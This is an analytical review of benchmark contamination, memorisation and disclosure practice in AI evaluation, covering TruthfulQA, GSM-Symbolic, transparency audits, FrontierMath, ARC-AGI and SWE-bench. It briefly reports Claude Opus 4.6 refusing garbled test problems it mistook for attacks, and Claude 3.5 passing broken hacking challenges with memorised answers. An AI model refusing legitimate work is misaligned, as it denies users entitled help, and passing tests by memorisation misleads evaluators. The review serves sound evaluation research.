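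Results were very different on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Developers have used it as a safety benchmark. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote new questions to match part of it and tested 20 models. Models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 13.1 for GPT-3.5, so leading models were affected too. Because a higher score means a model repeated fewer falsehoods, the inflated scores make models look safer.

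Both results depend on the new questions being as hard as the old ones. Haimes and colleagues required their set to pass four checks:

- Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to do about equally well on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart had to fail, and managed 53.7% where guessing gives 50%.
- People asked to pick the new question out of three had to fail too, and were right 31.3% of the time where guessing gives 33.3%.
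- The questions had to resemble one another in meaning to a similar degree.

These checks are unusually careful, but passing them means only that the researchers found no significant difference. For Davinci-002, one of the older models, the estimated difference in difficulty was 3.3 points, give or take 8, so difficulty could explain part of an 11-point gap.

Old models' scores are also a poor test of whether two datasets are equally difficult. Haimes and colleagues compare the models to a primary-school pupil who may get the same mark on a school mathematics exam and on one that includes university material, because the hardest questions on each are out of reach. They tried to reduce this problem by giving the old models worked examples and several guesses. The same weakness affects GSM1k, which was compared with GSM8K using GPT-2 and another early model. When Haimes and colleagues applied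 their own checks to the 50 GSM1k problems then public, they could distinguish them from GSM8K problems by a small but significant margin. However, human volunteers solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes (4.36 against 4.07), so GSM1k probably wasn't harder for people.

Haimes and colleagues attribute the TruthfulQA gap to "evaluation gaming", but their evidence doesn't show intent. A developer who scrapes the web without checking for TruthfulQA could produce the same gap by accident.

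A matched test can also reproduce the faults of the original. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that a simple classifier using six surface features could often pick out the correct answers in TruthfulQA without using any knowledge of the subject. The problem was much worse in the HaluEval QA benchmark, where the classifier's AUROC was 0.973. If new questions copy the style of the old ones closely enough to pass for them, they may well contain the same clues. A model could then get equal scores on both sets, with no inflation from exposure, and still not be very truthful.

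Both comparisons now describe an earlier generation of models. Haimes and colleagues guarantee their set only for models whose training data ends before 2024, because parts of the set went online that year. Zhang, Da and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. Neither set can show whether current models have the same gaps, so finding out would require a new one.

The gaps may matter less when the goal is to rank models. Talwar notes that when researchers rebuilt two famous image benchmarks, models did noticeably worse on the new pictures but stayed in nearly the same order. A stable order doesn't help with a safety threshold, which depends on the score itself.

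### Altering the old items

Altering a public test takes much less work than writing a new one. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates so testers could change the names and numbers or add clauses. Changing only the names left scores close to the originals. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and adding clauses lowered them further. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

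Many people took such results as evidence that models had memorised their answers. Changing names had only a small effect, which is evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, where a model recognises a problem by its exact wording. The effect of changing numbers fits memorisation better, but harder arithmetic could also explain it.

Later work has found smaller effects in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven kinds of change, at several strengths, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the researchers added distracting material, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of wording and format. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the GSM-Symbolic experiments and tested whether each model's drop was statistically significant. For models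 with a significant drop, the researchers also tried four other prompt formats and checked whether larger numbers in the altered problems could explain it. Both checks help to separate memorisation from other causes. Changing the prompt leaves the training data unchanged, so a drop that depended on the prompt would need another explanation.

Large drops still occur on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, lost 53% and 47% of their accuracy on average. But all the models did fairly well on problems reworded with synonyms. The open models had the most trouble with scrambled or visually encoded text, which tests a model's ability to read a strange format as much as its memory of the answer.

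Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, even though other closed models generally did well. According to the paper, the model mistook the garbled text for an attack and refused to answer. A tester who looked only at the size of the drop might have concluded that Claude had memorised the competition.

A better design would apply the same changes to problems written after the model's training cutoff. If scores fall by 20 points on both old and new problems, the changes made the problems harder and exposure explains none of the drop. If scores fall by 20 points on the old problems and 5 on the new ones, exposure is a plausible explanation for the 15-point difference.

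### Inflated scores and misled readers

These experiments measure how a model's score changes with what the model has seen or what the test contains, but not how the wording of a report changes what readers conclude. The two effects can be very different in size. Suppose a report applies the word "uncontaminated" to the test on which the model scores 69% when its true accuracy is 60%. A reader who already distrusts public benchmarks might ignore the word, guess 60% and be right. Another might believe it and be wrong by nine points. A third might take 69% as a measure of general mathematical ability and be wrong by much more, even if there had been no leak.

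To measure how the word "held-out" affects readers' predictions, researchers would have to show people the same result with that label, with no label, or with a full account of who had access to the test items, then ask them to predict the model's score on new questions. The exposure experiments would supply the correct score to compare with those predictions, but they don't measure the word's effect on readers.

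## Audits of what papers and model reports disclose

Readers depend on the published report to judge how far exposure or weak elicitation has distorted a score. Several groups of researchers have audited papers and model reports to see how often they include the necessary facts. The results depend heavily on the coding rule, which defines what a document must contain to get credit, so the same model can pass one audit and fail another.

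### Who reports train-test overlap

Zhang and colleagues examined one flagship model from each of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. A model passed if its training data were public, or if the developer had reported the data's overlap with public benchmarks in enough detail and explained the method clearly. Nine models passed, four for open training data and five for a published analysis. Of the other 21, 20 had no published analysis, and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google described its method in too little detail. Three developers released new information after the researchers contacted them, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the nine include these three.

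An analysis could pass regardless of its quality, because Zhang and colleagues chose not to judge the methods, which they found inconsistent and often opaque. GPT-4 therefore passed, even though OpenAI's claim of no contamination on Codeforces problems is the paper's main example of a claim that was later discredited.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the flagship model each had in May 2025. None adequately disclosed train-test overlap, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall. Twelve published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce them. Only four companies published risk evaluations when they released the model, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's.

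Two members of the team scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A "no" in an audit without that step may therefore sometimes mean the auditors missed something.

More recently, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's questions to 41 releases from 17 families of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its search closed in August 2026. None of the releases met the overlap criterion, not even the 14 whose developers gave substantial access to training code and data.

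| Audit | Sample | What earned credit for overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 flagship models, results before September 2024 | Public training data, or overlap figures with a clear method | 9 of 30 |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies' flagship models as of May 2025 | The developer measures overlap with its capability tests and discloses it | 0 of 13 |
| Islam and Zaman | 41 open releases up to August 2026 | The same, for pretraining data and all relevant evaluations | 0 of 41 |

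The failures in the last column reflect a stricter rule, not a collapse in disclosure. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 passed the first audit but failed the third, because Islam and Zaman required overlap information for every relevant evaluation and gave no credit on this question for open data alone. A stricter rule may also explain why OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer passed the first audit but failed the second, which covered newer models.

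Islam and Zaman applied one rule throughout, so their results give some evidence on trends. In 24 comparisons of successive releases within ten families, the overall disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 points out of 24 over six releases. A lower score means that readers can't assume the filtering described in an old report applies to the new model. It doesn't establish that anyone became more secretive, because a developer could lose points by keeping the same procedure and not mentioning it again.

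The coding in this audit is harder to trust than in the other two. A language model, GPT-5.6, drafted the codes, one author checked them, and the other author then checked the same records. Nobody coded the documents independently, so the audit has no measure of how often two people would have agreed.

### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

Reed and colleagues looked more closely at fewer documents. They examined the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They assessed the reporting of each chemical or biological benchmark against STREAM, a reporting standard that several of the researchers had helped write, and rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The paper describes 28 criteria in its method but counts 23 in its results.

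At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria for at least one test, and none satisfied the other seven. Each report satisfied far fewer for any single test. OpenAI's satisfied the most for a test of laboratory protocols, with 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and Google DeepMind's satisfied no more than five for any test. The omissions also differed between developers. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores for comparison.

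Comparing a model's scores with human scores can change how worrying a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but couldn't judge how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did.

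The seven unmet criteria included giving a sample question with its answer, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private 33-question test on biological weapons but showed none of the questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall or planning.

Three reports are too few to describe an industry. Reed and colleagues picked them partly because they were unusually detailed, so typical reports from that period probably disclosed less. Two analysts coded most of the tests separately before the group settled disagreements, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, and the paper gives no agreement statistic. Reed and colleagues expected reasonable people to dispute some of their judgements.

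### One model, several reporters

For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers public test results into one database, which by June 2026 held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the settings needed to rerun the test, and 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one setting.

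Most tests had only two required settings: temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps, the researchers also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits placed on the run, and found these missing every time. A result with both basic settings could still lack the prompt, the number of attempts and any information about contamination, so the other 3.5% are not necessarily reproducible.

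The 96.5% may also overstate how much developers leave out, because software imported many of the results from leaderboards and testing tools, and settings that developers gave in PDFs may never have reached the database. Among 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside party, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings, while the outside parties' entries contained 16.6%. The zero seems more likely to come from a gap in the import than from every developer omitting these settings.

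The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields (three of 28) filled in. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card, which another program had generated from published papers and data repositories. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and those without scored 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no matching card.

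For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The paper also reports that only 7.2% of all pairs with several reporters showed such a difference, but those pairs probably include many whose reporters had no metric in common and so could not disagree.

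Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lowest score means about 14 times as many errors as the highest. With 500 problems, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but either score could be accurate for the settings that organisation used.

In a second example, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the paper doesn't give the size for either score, so the scores may be for different models, which would be a fault in the labelling rather than the test.

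The 5% threshold does not account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers add 6.7 points, so two careful runs of the same model could easily count as a disagreement. Error bars would help readers spot such cases, but researchers rarely report them, according to Angulo and colleagues, who cite a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues.

### Whether outsiders can apply the contamination terms

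Most of these audits assumed that a careful reader could tell whether a document had disclosed something. Angulo and colleagues tested this for their own five types of contamination. They gave a manual to two coders who had not helped design the types, and had them separately code 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before coding began.

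For each document, the coders found the first capability score in the main text and judged only what the document disclosed about that test. This rule made a system card with 50 tests comparable to a report with one, and it stopped coders from picking the best-documented result. It also meant that a card got no credit for a careful contamination check on its tenth benchmark.

The coders checked each document for eight items: the five types of contamination, scores for subgroups of questions, elicitation, and whether anyone could generate fresh questions for the test. They gave a 2 if the document stated the information, 1 if it mentioned the subject without the necessary detail, 0 if they searched and found nothing, and "not applicable" if the item could not apply. An assurance that a test was uncontaminated, with no method given, scored 1 for direct contamination and 0 for the other four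 types.

In the manual's worked example, a system card reports scores by subject on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and mentions a single attempt, an unnamed internal testing system, a training cut-off date and disabled network access. It gets a 2 for both subgroups and acquired contamination. It gets a 1 for elicitation, because nobody could look up the unnamed system, and a 1 for temporal contamination, because it never compares the cut-off with the dates of the questions. It gets a 0 for everything else.

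After exclusions, 38 documents remained. These are the rates of disclosure, with the coders' agreement on the 29 documents that they had not used for practice:

| Item | Fully stated | At least mentioned | Same code from both coders | Weighted kappa | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scores | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Elicitation | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
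| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Fresh test items | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

No document covered all five types of contamination. Nearly all the documents mentioned elicitation, but only five named or fully described the testing system and also gave at least two further details, such as the number of attempts and the computing budget.

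The system cards did worst, with none of the 12 fully disclosing any of the eight items. Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would report elicitation more often than benchmark papers, but 0% of the cards did, compared with 21% of the papers. One likely reason is that a card covers dozens of tests and has little room for each. The 12 cards came from only four organisations, and even if they were independent, finding no full disclosure would be compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about 22%.

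### What kappa measures

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one code is very common. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement coders would reach if each kept their own mix of codes but assigned them to documents at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for codes that are close, so here a 2 against a 1 counts as half an agreement. A 2 against a 0, or "not applicable" against any other code, counts as no agreement.

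Averaged over the eight items, weighted agreement was 0.759 and chance agreement was 0.693. Kappa was therefore (0.759 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693), or about 0.21, which means the coders' agreement was only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect.

Pooling all eight items raises kappa to 0.46, even though the coders agreed exactly as often. Kappa rises because pooling lowers chance agreement from 0.693 to 0.554, which gives the coders credit for noticing that documents usually mention elicitation and seldom mention derivative contamination. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat the separate kappas, which range from 0.00 to 0.35, as their result.

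Kappa has a known weakness when a category is rare. Suppose one coder gives all 29 documents a 0, and the other gives 23 a 0 and six a 1. They agree on 79% of the documents, but because the first coder always answers 0, shuffling the second coder's answers would produce the same 79%, so kappa is zero. Something like this probably happened with derivative and distributional contamination, where the confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.00 to 0.00.

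Gwet's AC2 statistic keeps its estimate of chance agreement low when one code dominates. In the example with 29 documents, the simplest version of the statistic is about 0.75. The researchers had decided in advance that an AC2 below 0.6 would count as poor agreement for any item that was not rare. Subgroup scores (0.43) and acquired contamination (0.50) were not rare, so by this rule their coding is still unreliable.

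The high AC2 figures for derivative, temporal and distributional contamination mostly reflect agreement that documents did not mention these types. There were too few mentions to test whether the coders would agree on a real disclosure. Elicitation passes the threshold by only 0.03, in a sample of 29, and the coders gave it the same code less than half the time.

### What the coders disagreed about

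Angulo and colleagues conclude that the coders disagreed mainly about when an item applies, rather than about what a document states. The disputes over acquired contamination fit that conclusion, since ten of the 18 that remained were about whether this type of contamination could apply. One coder marked it "not applicable" for several tests in which the model had access to a code repository or other tools. During the study, the researchers sent both coders the same clarification, and both changed their answers but still did not agree.

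Across all eight items, however, only ten of the 98 disputed codes involved "not applicable". Most disputes were about how much a document had to disclose to receive a given code. For elicitation, one coder accepted that 11 documents had identified their testing system and the other did not. Combining partial and full disclosure into one code would have raised agreement from 65% to 73%, while combining partial disclosure with absence would have raised it to 78%. The coders therefore disagreed more often about whether a passage counted as disclosure than about whether the disclosure was complete.

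Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the coders were judging different tests. They picked the same benchmark as the first capability score in only 25 of 35 documents. In the other ten, their codes could differ even if they understood every term in the same way.

Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because one coder later recoded five documents and reached a kappa of 0.84 with their own earlier codes. The second coder was supposed to do the same but didn't, so this shows only one person's consistency on five documents. Two coders who are each consistent could still have read the manual differently, and a study with only one pair of coders can't establish whether other pairs would agree more.

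Disagreement on this scale also makes some of the disclosure rates uncertain. A member of the design team settled the disputed codes by going back to the documents. Depending on how the disputes were resolved, the share of documents that fully disclosed their controls on acquired contamination could range from 0% to 45%, and the share with subgroup scores from 14% to 51%. The finding on derivative contamination is more certain, because it stays at 0% however the disputes are resolved.

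The coders at least had a manual that defined every term, but readers of a system card often get no definition of "uncontaminated".

### Missing information and wrong scores

None of these researchers checked whether the scores were right. Nearly all worked only from published documents, without searching training data or rerunning the tests. A model would fail every audit of overlap if its developer had filtered the data thoroughly but written nothing about it. Islam and Zaman say their own zeros record insufficient disclosure, not the absence of a practice. A developer could also pass by publishing a detailed analysis that is wrong.

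Because so few developers disclose anything, a missing overlap analysis is only a weak warning sign. Suppose 15% of developers with clean tests publish an analysis, compared with 5% of those whose tests have leaked. Developers with leaked tests are then only 1.12 times as likely to publish nothing (95% against 85%), which should hardly change a reader's mind. If 90% of developers with clean tests published an analysis, those with leaked tests would be 9.5 times as likely to publish nothing (95% against 10%), and readers would have good reason to be suspicious when an analysis was missing.

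## Cases in which a term was corrected or contested

Occasionally someone checks whether a published score is right, using new questions, the training data or knowledge of who had access to the test. The developer or the test's owner then has to correct or defend the wording of its claim.

Such cases show that a fault happens, and usually how, but not how often, because nobody knows how many results received equally close scrutiny and passed. The known cases also come from famous benchmarks, which many people examine, and from companies that publish their mistakes, so any list of corrections omits developers that never issue them.

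Zhang and colleagues recount the classic example, OpenAI's claim that GPT-4's Codeforces results were free of contamination. A Twitter post discredited the claim using only a few problems with known dates and no access to the training data. The score still described GPT-4's performance on OpenAI's test set, but it was no longer good evidence that the model could solve new problems.

Zhang and colleagues give another example from "capture the flag" hacking challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string. Anthropic had described its models' progress on these challenges as a "zero to one" moment. Transluce, a research lab, then found that Claude 3.5 was "solving" broken challenges by writing out memorised answers. A correct answer to a broken task is one of the clearest signs of memorisation, but it doesn't show how much of the models' progress came from memory.

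### FrontierMath and "strongly held out"

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, added later, is research-level. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI employees publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out".

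OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and the public found out on the day o3 was announced, from a one-sentence acknowledgement in a new version of Epoch's paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A contractor then complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions.

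Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions of all but 50. It adds that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, which Epoch received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

The problems may still have been "strongly held out" from OpenAI's training, since OpenAI had a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on them. But OpenAI had access to the problems, and according to the complaint, most of the mathematicians had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

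Epoch's first correction was also loose. Besiroglu wrote that an "unseen-by-OpenAI" hold-out set allowed Epoch to verify results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for o3's score before using it. The later clarification added that OpenAI would receive the set's 50 problem statements but not the solutions.

Access can also inflate a score without any training on the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI could have used FrontierMath to check a "process reward model", a second model that grades the steps of a solution, though it does not claim that OpenAI did. One commenter doubts that this would have been much of an advantage, since OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems or hired mathematicians to write more. That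 reasonably answers the worry that access speeds up AI progress, but choosing between versions of a model by their FrontierMath results would still inflate the FrontierMath score.

When Epoch tested o3, the model scored only about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. A leak would not easily explain the drop from 25%, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so memorised answers would have helped there too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests other reasons. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing time, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The term "held-out" describes none of these differences, any of which could have changed what the 25% meant.

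### Comparing the problems OpenAI had with those it did not

"Held-out" has two meanings within FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, so Epoch has held out only the answers to the other 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch has held out the other 20 completely. Epoch can now compare a model's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the rest.

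The results below also draw on Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and, for the oldest model, on its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, in either of two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
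| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce. If access explained the whole gap, GPT-5.4 Pro's true score on those tiers would be 42% instead of the 50% Epoch AI reported. Epoch correctly says the gap is not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is compatible with both no leak and a serious one.

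In Tier 4, by contrast, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch says this difference isn't significant either. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro and about 0.03 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and many researchers would call the second result significant. Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so either the gap is due to chance or the 20 held-out problems are easier. The three Tier 4 rows aren't independent evidence, because they use the same 48 problems.

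Epoch AI's summary of the GPT-5.2 Pro result, "no evidence of over-fitting", is fair, but the comparison could conceal a leak if the held-out problems are easier. Suppose a model as able as GPT-5.4 Pro, with no exposure, would solve 55% of the held-out problems and 10% of the others. GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the others would then be 15 points too high. Testers could isolate the difference in difficulty by applying the same split to a model whose developer never had the solutions.

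Other systems have done well on Tier 4 without such access. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind test in which Epoch's staff entered the problems and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, five more than GPT-5.4 Pro. This result makes it more plausible that OpenAI's models solved the problems honestly, but it is not evidence about what OpenAI trained on.

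Holding a problem out doesn't guarantee that a model will solve it the way its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows web search because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too, so the answer counts. But the problem tested the model's ability to search the literature more than its ability to do the mathematics, and keeping the problem more secret wouldn't have changed that.

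### Errors in the held-out problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The proportion was higher after human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June 2026 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

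Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and says that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the leading model came from a company without OpenAI's access. For about a year and a half, the earlier scores had understated what models could do. Most claims that one model was better than another would still hold after the revision, but a claim that a model fell below some fixed level of mathematical ability might not.

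Keeping the problems secret probably made the errors last longer, because outsiders couldn't check the problems and report mistakes. The errors also weaken Epoch's comparison between the held-out problems and the rest, which used the old version. If faulty problems were more common among the 28 that OpenAI had, they would explain part of the Tier 4 gap.

Errors in an answer key can help reveal a leak, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat mistakes that a model solving the problems correctly would not make. If OpenAI's models had given Epoch's wrong answers much more often than other companies' models did, that would have been stronger evidence of a leak than any of the percentages in the table.

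### Claude Opus 4.5 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle usually gives two or three pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The foundation wants to measure reasoning about novel patterns, so it matters what a model has practised on. The benchmark has a public training set, a public test set, and a semi-private set that the foundation uses for official scores.

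In the first version of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model on only the public training set. The card also included a chart of scores on the public test set, which a reader would naturally have assumed was held out. Anthropic had mixed the two public sets together and divided them again, so the model had trained on puzzles from the public test set. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the chart with one of scores on the semi-private set.

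The old chart was no longer evidence of how the model would do on new puzzles. The headline score of 80.0% didn't change, because the foundation had measured it on the semi-private set, which Anthropic says it did not train on. But the correction slightly changes what that score means, because the model had practised on a wider range of these puzzles than readers first thought. Practice on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest, as it did in the experiments on story-based reasoning problems. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic did no specific training, but those puzzles are harder, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of practice.

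The corrected wording is still loose. Anthropic says it trained on "a reshuffled train/test split comprising both" public sets, which could mean all the public puzzles or only those in the new training portion. It also states in the changelog that all reported numbers came from the semi-private set, just after explaining that the old chart's numbers did not. It calls the set "private" in the body of the card but "semi-private" in the changelog.

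Anthropic could settle the main question by checking its own records. When people accused OpenAI of cheating on ARC-AGI with o3, OpenAI denied it, and outsiders could not check. Zhang and colleagues argue that such disputes erode trust more than proven cases do.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as "SWE-bench Verified". "Verified" meant that engineers had found the problems solvable and the tests fair. It did not mean that models hadn't seen the fixes, which were public.

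OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the tests were unfair and that models had seen some of the fixes. The company had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

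OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the reference fix and up to 15 turns to elicit details from each model. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself. All three models could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. OpenAI's phrase "all frontier models we tested" therefore refers to three models, and OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each one could reproduce this way.

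The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini received only a problem's identifier and wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers, which is hard to explain except by memory.
- Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but these are lines that the fix *deleted*. Any old copy of the project contains them, and a model taking the test would have them in front of it anyway.
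- GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that the fix added, and OpenAI calls this the exact fix. But the model put them before the step that fills in a missing username, and the real fix has them after it, so its version would behave differently.

The examples leave little doubt that the models had seen the projects' code, and that Gemini had also seen the fix. They don't show how much this raised any model's score. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, but doesn't estimate the effect in points. In Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, removing the suspect problems shrank the model's lead by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that most of the lead was real.

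In OpenAI's review, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these had serious flaws. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that were not in the problem description. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out, such as fixes to two other bugs.

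The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI checked, which it picked because they were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some of the 362 problems OpenAI didn't check may also be flawed.

The two faults reinforce each other because unfair tests lower scores least for models that have seen the answers. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while an equally good programmer who has never seen it will fail. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%. Further gains of a few points could therefore have come from memory, lucky guesses or real skill, and it would be impossible to tell which from the score alone.

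### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. The company's questioning procedure had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI presented the new test as less contaminated, and its evidence for that narrow claim was reasonable.

OpenAI later audited the tasks and withdrew the recommendation. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed 200 (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers, five per task, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults the filter overlooked. A commenter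 on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

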